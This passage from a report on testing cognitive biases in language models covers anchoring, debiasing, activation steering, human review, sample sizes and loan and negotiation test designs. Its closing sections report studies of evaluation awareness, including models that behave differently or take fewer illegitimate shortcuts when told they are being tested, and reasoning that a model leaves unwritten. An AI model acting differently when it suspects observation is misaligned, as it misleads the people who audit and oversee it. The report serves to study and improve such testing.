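| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 → 27.5 | 11.2 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 → 15.4 | 6.9 → 18.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.7 → 25.4 | 13.1 → 32.6 |

The steps helped Nemotron with both kinds of problem and made the other three models worse at both. A fifth model, gpt-oss-120b, made almost no errors either way. The experiment had only eight Bayes' rule problems and three pairs of group problems, and many of the answers used odd scales such as 0 to 13, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a reasoning procedure that helps one model will help another, even on the task it was designed for.

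### Instructions that overshoot

Telling a model to disregard something is unreliable, though it takes less work than redesigning the question. In the mortgage tests, anti-bias instructions helped some models and widened the gap in others. Instructions about cognitive bias have been just as unreliable. The multi-estimate study cites work by Lou and Sun in which strong GPT models kept anchoring despite both step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

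The same study tested hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Models estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what happened. In separate conversations, they learned the outcome and were told to disregard it when making their estimate. People usually give a higher probability when they know the outcome. Four model set-ups gave a slightly lower one, as if they were overcorrecting. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the drop was larger with more reasoning, at 1.9 points with low effort and 4.0 points with high effort. Most of the drop at high effort remained without the instruction to disregard the outcome, so the model may have already learned to compensate for hindsight, though the study didn't establish the cause.

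Huang and colleagues tried general debiasing instructions on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in opinion questions, but lowered average accuracy on judgement questions by 4.4 points. Some of the largest drops were on questions about money. Accuracy fell from 82% to 63% on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long. It fell from 33% to 17% on mental accounting, the practice of treating money differently according to its source or purpose. Accuracy on framing questions, however, rose from 18% to 24%.

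"Accuracy" here means matching the answer the model gave without the trigger. An instruction that made the model generally more cautious could therefore lower the score without making the model more biased. Even so, an instruction that passed a test on the order of options would have been a poor choice for investment questions.

### Subtracting a direction from the model's activity

A developer can also try to remove a bias inside the model, much as researchers shifted Gemma's attitude to risk. At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies biased reasoning.

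They wrote pairs of prompts containing the same task but opposite guidance. For judgement biases, one version said that similar past cases often provide reliable indicators, and the other said that they don't. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and averaged them over hundreds or thousands of pairs. The difference is the direction they wanted:

v = average activations after "trust the shortcut" − average activations after "question the shortcut"

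While the model answers a new question, a program subtracts a multiple of that direction from its activations, h:

new h = h − αv

The number α sets how much of v is subtracted from the activations. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 2) after the first kind of prompt and (4, 2) after the second. Then v is (1, 0), and an α of 0.5 changes activations of (6, 3) to (5.5, 3).

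Huang and colleagues report that this reduced bias by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, across four families of bias. The effect also held for new question templates. A direction learned from one family lowered the bias score by 0.13 on average in the other families, compared with 0.14 in its own.

Random directions also lowered the score, which weakens this result as evidence of transfer. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 random directions of the same length, the learned direction did not do significantly better in any of the eight combinations of model and bias family, and in three the random directions did slightly better on average. Disturbing the model's activations in almost any way seems to lower the score, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned direction represents a bias.

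The method also harms the model's other abilities more than Llama's benchmark results suggest. Llama lost almost nothing on 25 general benchmarks, but those tests used a strength of 0.1, which lowered its bias scores by only 0.05 to 0.09. The 26% to 32% reductions in Llama required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. In an early check, a strength of 0.5 cut accuracy on simple factual questions from 100% to 6.7%. Qwen needed a strength of about 2 for judgement biases, and lost an average of 19 percentage points across the benchmarks.

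The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a bank using a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The directions found in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, so a developer would have to find them again for each model.

### People who edit a model's offer

Human review could catch errors that these technical remedies miss, but a reviewer may reject good proposals. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the chips, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" suggested a move, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" moved without asking for approval. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

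In simulations without people, the agents achieved 59.5% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier experiment. Groups of people with access to the delegate scored 8.4 percentage points higher than those earlier groups, while groups with the coach scored 2.6 points higher and groups with the advisor 0.6. Only the delegate's effect was significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Players still preferred the advisor, which 44% would choose again, compared with 19% for the delegate.

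| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of offers made with AI help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Joint gain from an accepted offer made with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain from an accepted offer made without it | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players changed 29.4% of the offers they requested from the advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of coached players changed their offer after hearing the coach's comments. The researchers suggest that people return to cautious swaps that look even, which can preserve trust but miss possible gains.

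The table only partly supports this explanation. After editing, accepted offers from the advisor were almost as good as the delegate's. Players also used the delegate for a smaller share of their offers than the advisor, so bypassing the AI can't explain the gap either. The largest difference is in the offers players wrote without help, which were much better in delegate games. The delegate's good offers may have set an example, but the advisor's offers were of similar quality and had no such effect. Time pressure may also have mattered, since waiting for the model took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn and left less time to consider its advice.

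The experiment did nothing to bias the model's offers, so it shows that people gave up useful help but doesn't test whether they would have noticed an offer distorted by an anchor.

### Reviewers and a biased recommendation

The best evidence on biased recommendations comes from lending and hiring, though it concerns disparities between groups. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The bankers' applicants had played a game in which they received money, tripled it through an investment and decided how much to repay. The bankers' pay depended on how much their chosen applicants repaid.

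Some professionals worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a prediction program, which was not a language model. One version of the program used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. A "fair" version left both out. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those who were warned were just as likely to follow the program as those who had the fair version. The fair version reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it in line with their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

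In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that reviewers followed the program's advice in 55% of cases. That is close to the rate of about half expected if they had chosen between two applicants at random, and it fits an earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) that reviewers largely ignored the advice. The problem was that they didn't selectively reject discriminatory advice.

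In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted and asked for better guidance on when to override the program. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as those for credit scoring. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

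A numerical bias would probably be even harder for a reviewer to notice than a preference for men, because a single credit limit looks reasonable whether or not an anchor has moved it. Review could even strengthen anchoring. Return to the invented lender whose model sets limits $2,000 higher after a high random recommendation than after a low one. A reviewer who sets the final limit halfway between the model's figure and their own independent estimate cuts the difference to

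0.5 × 2,000 = $1,000

But if the reviewer has also read the recommendation, and it moves their own estimate by $3,000, the difference becomes

0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 3,000 = $2,500

which is larger than it would be without any review.

The lender could hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has written down a figure. This may protect the reviewer from the model's mistakes, but the trading game suggests that the reviewer may also ignore most of its corrections. Coached players in that game had to decide whether to accept an offer before they heard the coach's opinion, and they kept their original decision 96% of the time.

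## What must a study show before its result is applied to credit or negotiation?

A lender using a published bias score for a model, or planning its own test, has to know how far the result applies. Specialists in measurement call this construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, often lack evidence of it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% came with evidence of validity, 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting, and 16.0% with statistical tests or margins of error. Fewer than one in ten used a complete real-world task. The percentages are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article. The review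 also covered benchmarks of every kind, not bias tests in particular.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself. Bias researchers can make the same mistake. They can easily turn "this model scored 0.2 on an anchoring task" into "this model anchors", which assumes that the bias carries over beyond that task. Eight questions help to prevent this.

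| Question | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Do both tasks measure the same bias? | mistaking caution or weak arithmetic for anchoring |
| What is the right answer in the applied task? | counting sensible use of information as bias |
| Does the effect survive rewording and new items? | generalising from one odd or famous question |
| Does the laboratory score predict the applied effect across models? | choosing a model by an irrelevant score |
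| Did the test cover the deployed system or only the bare model? | missing the effect of instructions, tools and cut-offs |
| How do the people now making the decision perform? | rejecting a model that is less biased than they are |
| What does the bias cost, and who pays? | confusing a detectable effect with a harmful one |
| Does the result hold for the next model version? | relying on an expired result |

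The order matters. Two scores that measure different biases aren't worth correlating, however many models took part.

### Which bias the test measures, and against what

One prompt can trigger several biases at once. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for difficult estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. A note said that the user had a bet with a friend: an estimate above 30 million would send a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. The model might shade its answer towards the good cause, but 30 million could also act as an anchor. The researchers therefore ran a second version with the causes swapped. Both versions contain the same number, so anchoring on it can't explain a difference between them. The score was

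bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning 90% of their answers fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, meaning 58% did.

A test of anchoring, by contrast, must change only the number. In a loan file, it must again label the number as random, so that the number isn't evidence about the applicant.

Bean and colleagues also suggest checking, once the data are collected, that a score correlates with tests of similar things and only with those. A model's laboratory anchoring index should therefore correlate with its anchoring on loan files, and much less with its framing effects on the same files. If it correlates equally well with everything, it probably measures how capable the model is.

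The applied task also needs a right answer. A random number, for example, should have no effect on the model's answer. The right answer can be calculated in some other cases, such as a choice between two index funds that differ only in their fees. Lending decisions can be checked against repayment, but only for the loans a bank made. Nobody finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so repayment records are far better for identifying careless approvals than unjustified refusals.

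### Five scenarios and a thousand runs

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reliability, and Mikaelson and colleagues apply both to models. Test-retest reliability means that the same test gives the same result when repeated, and parallel-forms reliability means that different versions of a test give the same result. A model can have the first without the second. Jev, for example, was always right on the original conjunction problem and always wrong on an edited one, so repeating either version alone would have given a consistent but misleading result.

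Repetition can't make up for a shortage of scenarios. If the true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of s, and a study uses k of them, the average has a standard error of at least

s ÷ √k

If the size of a bias varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average over five scenarios has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even if each scenario is run a million times. With a hundred scenarios, each run often enough, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

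The choice of test items matters as well as their number. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items solely from whatever data were easy to obtain. One of their examples is exams that forbid calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. A good lending test includes plenty of borderline files because they reveal most about a bias, but its average result must then be adjusted to match the share of such files among real applications. Suppose a high anchor raises approvals by 9 percentage points in borderline files and has no effect elsewhere. If a third of the test files are borderline, the test shows a 3-point effect, but if only a tenth of real applications are, the effect in practice is 0.9 points.

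### Nine models or 45

To show that laboratory scores predict applied ones, a study has to correlate them across models. The smallest correlation that reaches the usual 5% significance level with n models is

r = t ÷ √(t² + n − 2)

where t is a cut-off from Student's t distribution, about 2.36 for nine models and 2.02 for 45. With nine, the number that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, r must exceed about 0.67. With 45, the number that Knipper and colleagues tested, about 0.29 is enough.

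More prompts per model don't lower the bar, because n counts models. A million prompts each would still leave nine points on the graph. They help only by removing noise that hides a real correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between two scores is 0.7 and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is about 0.48. Once both scores are close to perfectly reliable, further prompts add nothing.

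A statistically significant correlation can still be very imprecise. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.92, so the laboratory score might be nearly useless or an excellent guide. With 45 models, the interval for the same correlation runs from 0.47 to 0.81. A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. That figure assumes the models are independent, but products built on the same pretrained model tend to share their biases.

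The existing comparisons fall well short of this. Cook and Kazinnik measured racial gaps in interest rates for five models, using a short prompt and a fuller one. The gaps under the two prompts have a correlation of −0.50, but with so few models only a correlation beyond 0.88 in either direction would be significant. Their results therefore can't show whether the gaps under the short prompt predict those under the fuller one. Sun and colleagues' results are more informative because the six models they tested had exactly the same order of boldness in the medical and investment tasks, which would happen by chance once in 720 times.

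General ability can also produce a correlation. Suppose laboratory anchoring and loan anchoring correlate at 0.5 across 45 models, and each correlates at −0.7 with the models' general ability. Once ability is held constant, the correlation that remains is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.02

The bias test would still rank the models somewhat usefully, but an ordinary capability benchmark would do it better.

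### Why a loan test needs 870 pairs

Within a single model, a paired test can show whether an earlier recommendation changes approvals. Suppose that the decision differs between the two versions of a file in 10% of pairs, and that the high recommendation raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points. In 870 pairs, the expected results are:

| Result for the pair | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
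| Same decision both times | 90% | 783 |
| Approved only with the high recommendation | 6.5% | about 57 |
| Approved only with the low recommendation | 3.5% | about 30 |

The 783 pairs with matching decisions contain no information about direction. McNemar's test, which Agarwal and colleagues used in their mortgage audit, therefore asks only whether the other 87 lean one way by more than chance would explain. If ψ is the share of pairs that differ and d is the gap in approval rates, the test statistic should be about

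d × √n ÷ √ψ = 0.03 × √870 ÷ √0.10 ≈ 2.80

Significance at the 5% level requires 1.96. The statistic varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1, so a study that expected exactly 1.96 would miss the effect half the time. Aiming 0.84 higher gives it an 80% chance of success, which statisticians call 80% power. Solving for n, with a small correction because a real gap slightly reduces the variation, gives

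n = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − d²))² ÷ d²

or about 870 pairs. A gap of 1 point instead of 3 would need about 7,850. If 20% of pairs differed, the 3-point gap would need about 1,740. That can easily happen when a model's answers vary from run to run, because some pairs then differ by luck alone. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by having their models always choose the likeliest next piece of text.

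Agarwal and colleagues have enough pairs overall (8,373), but only 44 came from Black neighbourhoods in California. If 10% of those 44 pairs differed, that would be about four. Even if all four differed in the same direction, the chance of a result that lopsided without any bias would be 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. The researchers rightly advise caution about that group.

### The system in use, the people it replaces and the cost

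Researchers usually test a model on its own, but customers use it inside a product whose standing instructions can change its biases. Betley and colleagues reran their donation test with the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude.ai chatbot. The bias fell by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although the instructions were not written for estimation questions. Another product's instructions could instead increase a bias.

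Two products can also respond differently to the same remedy. Betley and colleagues asked two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade answers in a spreadsheet that named a model as the writer of each answer. One model had written all the answers, but both tools gave higher grades to those labelled with a more capable model's name. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A lender should test the whole process, from the instructions to the approval cut-off and any human review.

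A study must also compare the process being tested with the alternative, such as human loan officers. Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. If a lender's model has an anchoring index of 0.1 on loan files and its loan officers have an index of 0.3, replacing the officers with the model would reduce anchoring, even though the model is biased. Officers are harder to measure because they would remember the first version of a file when judging the second, while a model can judge each version in a separate prompt. If officers see each file in only one version, detecting a rise in approvals from 47% to 50% takes about 4,360 files per version. Comparing the dollar amounts that officers recommend would usually take far fewer files.

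The cost of the bias may fall on someone other than the lender. Return to the invented bank that earns $5,000 on a repaid loan and loses $45,000 on a default. If an anchor makes it refuse an applicant with a true chance of 8%, its average loss is

0.92 × 5,000 − 0.08 × 45,000 = $1,000

and at the break-even point of 10% it loses nothing. Anchors probably change decisions mostly in such close cases. Suppose 5,000 applications a year carry a low earlier figure that cuts approvals by 3 percentage points. The bank then refuses 150 more people and loses perhaps $150,000, while each of the 150 may lose a home. An audit based on profit would hardly register the problem. In a negotiation, a worse price moves money from the user to the other side, so a measure of the total gain would miss it completely unless the deal failed.

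### A design with random recommendations

A test that meets most of these requirements is within a lender's means. It takes 900 past applications for credit, with extra borderline cases, and removes any earlier reviewer's figure. Its full system then sets a credit limit or refuses the applicant in five versions of each file, each in a separate prompt:

| Version | Earlier figure in the file |
|---|---|
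| A | none |
| B and C | $5,000 or $15,000, from an earlier reviewer |
| D and E | $5,000 or $15,000, from an unrelated random-number generator |

Any difference between the results of versions D and E is bias, because a random figure should carry no weight. The difference between B and C shows how closely the system follows reviewers, which is an error only if it gives them more weight than their record justifies. Researchers can use version A to detect any shift that occurs regardless of the figure, such as the lower grades GPT-4.1 gave whenever it saw an earlier score.

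If the differences between D and E have a standard deviation of $3,000 across files, the standard error of their average is $3,000 ÷ √900, or $100. The 95% interval is then the average plus or minus about $196, or 0.02 on the anchoring index. The 900 files are also enough to detect the 3-point gap in approvals if no more than about 10% of pairs differ.

The study should also measure anchoring in the same model under laboratory conditions, using a large set of general estimation questions with random numbers as anchors. The anchors should be equally extreme in both tasks so that the sizes of the effects can be compared fairly. Under Jacowitz and Kahneman's method, the $5,000 and $15,000 here would have to match the 15th and 85th percentiles of the limits in version A.

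To predict across models, a study must repeat everything with about 30 models in the same system, which takes 135,000 loan prompts. Most lenders would not pay for that many, but it is about half of the 267,936 evaluations that Agarwal and colleagues ran on four small models.

### A design with random opening offers

For bargaining, suppose an agent is buying a used delivery van worth $22,000 to its user. The prompt contains an independent appraiser's valuation of $20,000 and the lowest price the seller will accept, $17,000. It also says a computer picked the opening price at random. A coin toss sets that price at $22,000 or $26,000.

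The seller is a simple program. A coin flip sets its opening price, but its later asking prices are always $21,000, $20,000, $19,000 and $18,500, in that order, and it accepts any offer that reaches its next asking price. The opening price therefore gives no information about the van or the seller's limit, and has no effect on what the seller does later. The buyer's best strategy is the same for both opening prices, so any systematic difference in its behaviour between them is a mistake.

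The buyer's first counteroffer is the cleanest measure, because only the opening offer has come before it. If it averages $17,600 after the low opening and $18,000 after the high one, the anchoring index is 400 ÷ 4,000, or 0.1. The user cares more about the final result, which is $22,000 minus the price, or zero if there is no deal. Counting failed deals as zero keeps an agent from looking skilful just because it walked away from every expensive van. In separate runs, the researcher can ask the agent immediately after the opening what the van is worth. This shows whether the opening changed the agent's judgement of the van, and so its estimate, or only the tactics behind its counteroffer.

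If first counteroffers have a standard deviation of $1,500, a study would need about 430 negotiations per opening price to measure the index to within 0.05. The negotiations should cover many different items, for the same reason that a loan test needs many files.

Announcing that the number was drawn at random practically tells the agent to disregard it. A second set of negotiations should therefore leave out both the announcement and the seller's limit. Any effect of the number in that second set mixes bias with sensible inference, so the bias in ordinary bargaining probably lies between the effects measured in the two sets.

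In both designs, the researcher should fix in advance what would count for and against each kind of transfer. The margins below are one reasonable choice, for a model that clearly anchors in the laboratory:

| Kind of transfer | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | the random figure's index is clearly above zero | the whole interval lies below 0.03 |
| Similar size | the whole interval for the difference from the laboratory index lies within 0.1 of zero | that interval lies wholly outside the margin |
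| Prediction across models | a clearly positive correlation that remains after accounting for general ability | an interval that excludes correlations of 0.5 or more |

The van test would need more than 430 negotiations per opening to meet the strictest of these margins. An interval that includes both zero and the laboratory index doesn't show whether the bias carries over, although researchers often report it as "no effect". An effect of the reviewer's figure alone isn't evidence of anchoring.

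### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does at work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports growing difficulties with overseeing models. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's account of the findings. That test was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was not a choice task, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would suspect that an anchoring question or an altered loan file was a test.

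A model may also suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this distinction and asks Anthropic to publish the direction and size of the effect on behaviour. Results so far are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their benchmark behaviour, and work by Aranguri and Bloom in which it made one model refuse more often.

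The evidence closest to cognitive bias comes from Betley and colleagues, who began some of the donation prompts by saying that they were part of a model evaluation. The bias fell in almost all the models they tried, nearly disappearing in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversing in Gemini 3.1 Pro. If anchoring responds in the same way, a laboratory task that a model recognises as a test will understate the model's bias at work and falsely reassure a lender.

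Researchers can check for this in both designs by adding such a sentence to half of the prompts. If the index is 0.20 with or without the sentence, suspicion probably matters little. If the sentence lowers the index from 0.20 to 0.05, even 0.20 may be too low, because the model may also have suspected a test in some of the prompts without the sentence.

Reading the model's reasoning is a weaker check. Companies often show only a summary of it, and Betley and colleagues found clear mentions of a test in 2.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's summaries but in 5.1% of the full reasoning. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

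A lender can run a better test than an outside researcher, because it can mix altered copies of old files into an ordinary day's applications and discard the resulting decisions. The model then receives exactly the kind of input it receives in normal use. The van negotiation can't be disguised as well, at least in the version that announces a random price.

### After the next release

A study's result may no longer hold when the model changes. Mikaelson and colleagues measured the certainty equivalent (the sure amount a model values as much as a gamble) for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. In OpenAI's "mini" models, it rose from 7.23 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in GPT-4.1. Correcting for the first model's caution would therefore have made the second too willing to take risks. A new model may also refuse to answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did for 69% of the questions about token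 gambles on behalf of a person. If a study dropped those refusals without reporting them, it would be comparing one model's answers to all the questions with another's answers to only some of them.

A model's sensitivity to being tested can change just as abruptly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment on how often two Claude models took an illegitimate shortcut. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut the rate from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A lender that had found its old model behaved the same when told it was being tested would need to check again with the new one.

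Repeating a test is much easier if it exists as a program. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns the description of a published human experiment into a program that can run with any language model. Twelve researchers each used it to rebuild a study they knew, and together they had to review 98 details that the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or conflicting. Published descriptions evidently leave a lot out. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that models' answers depend on phrasing, option order and response format, so small details matter.

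The lender can rerun the loan design on a new release, using 4,500 prompts, before switching any real applications to the new model. It should keep the test files private and hold some back for later releases. Bean and colleagues warn that reused test items are more likely to appear in a model's training data, and a model trained on them may have memorized the answers.
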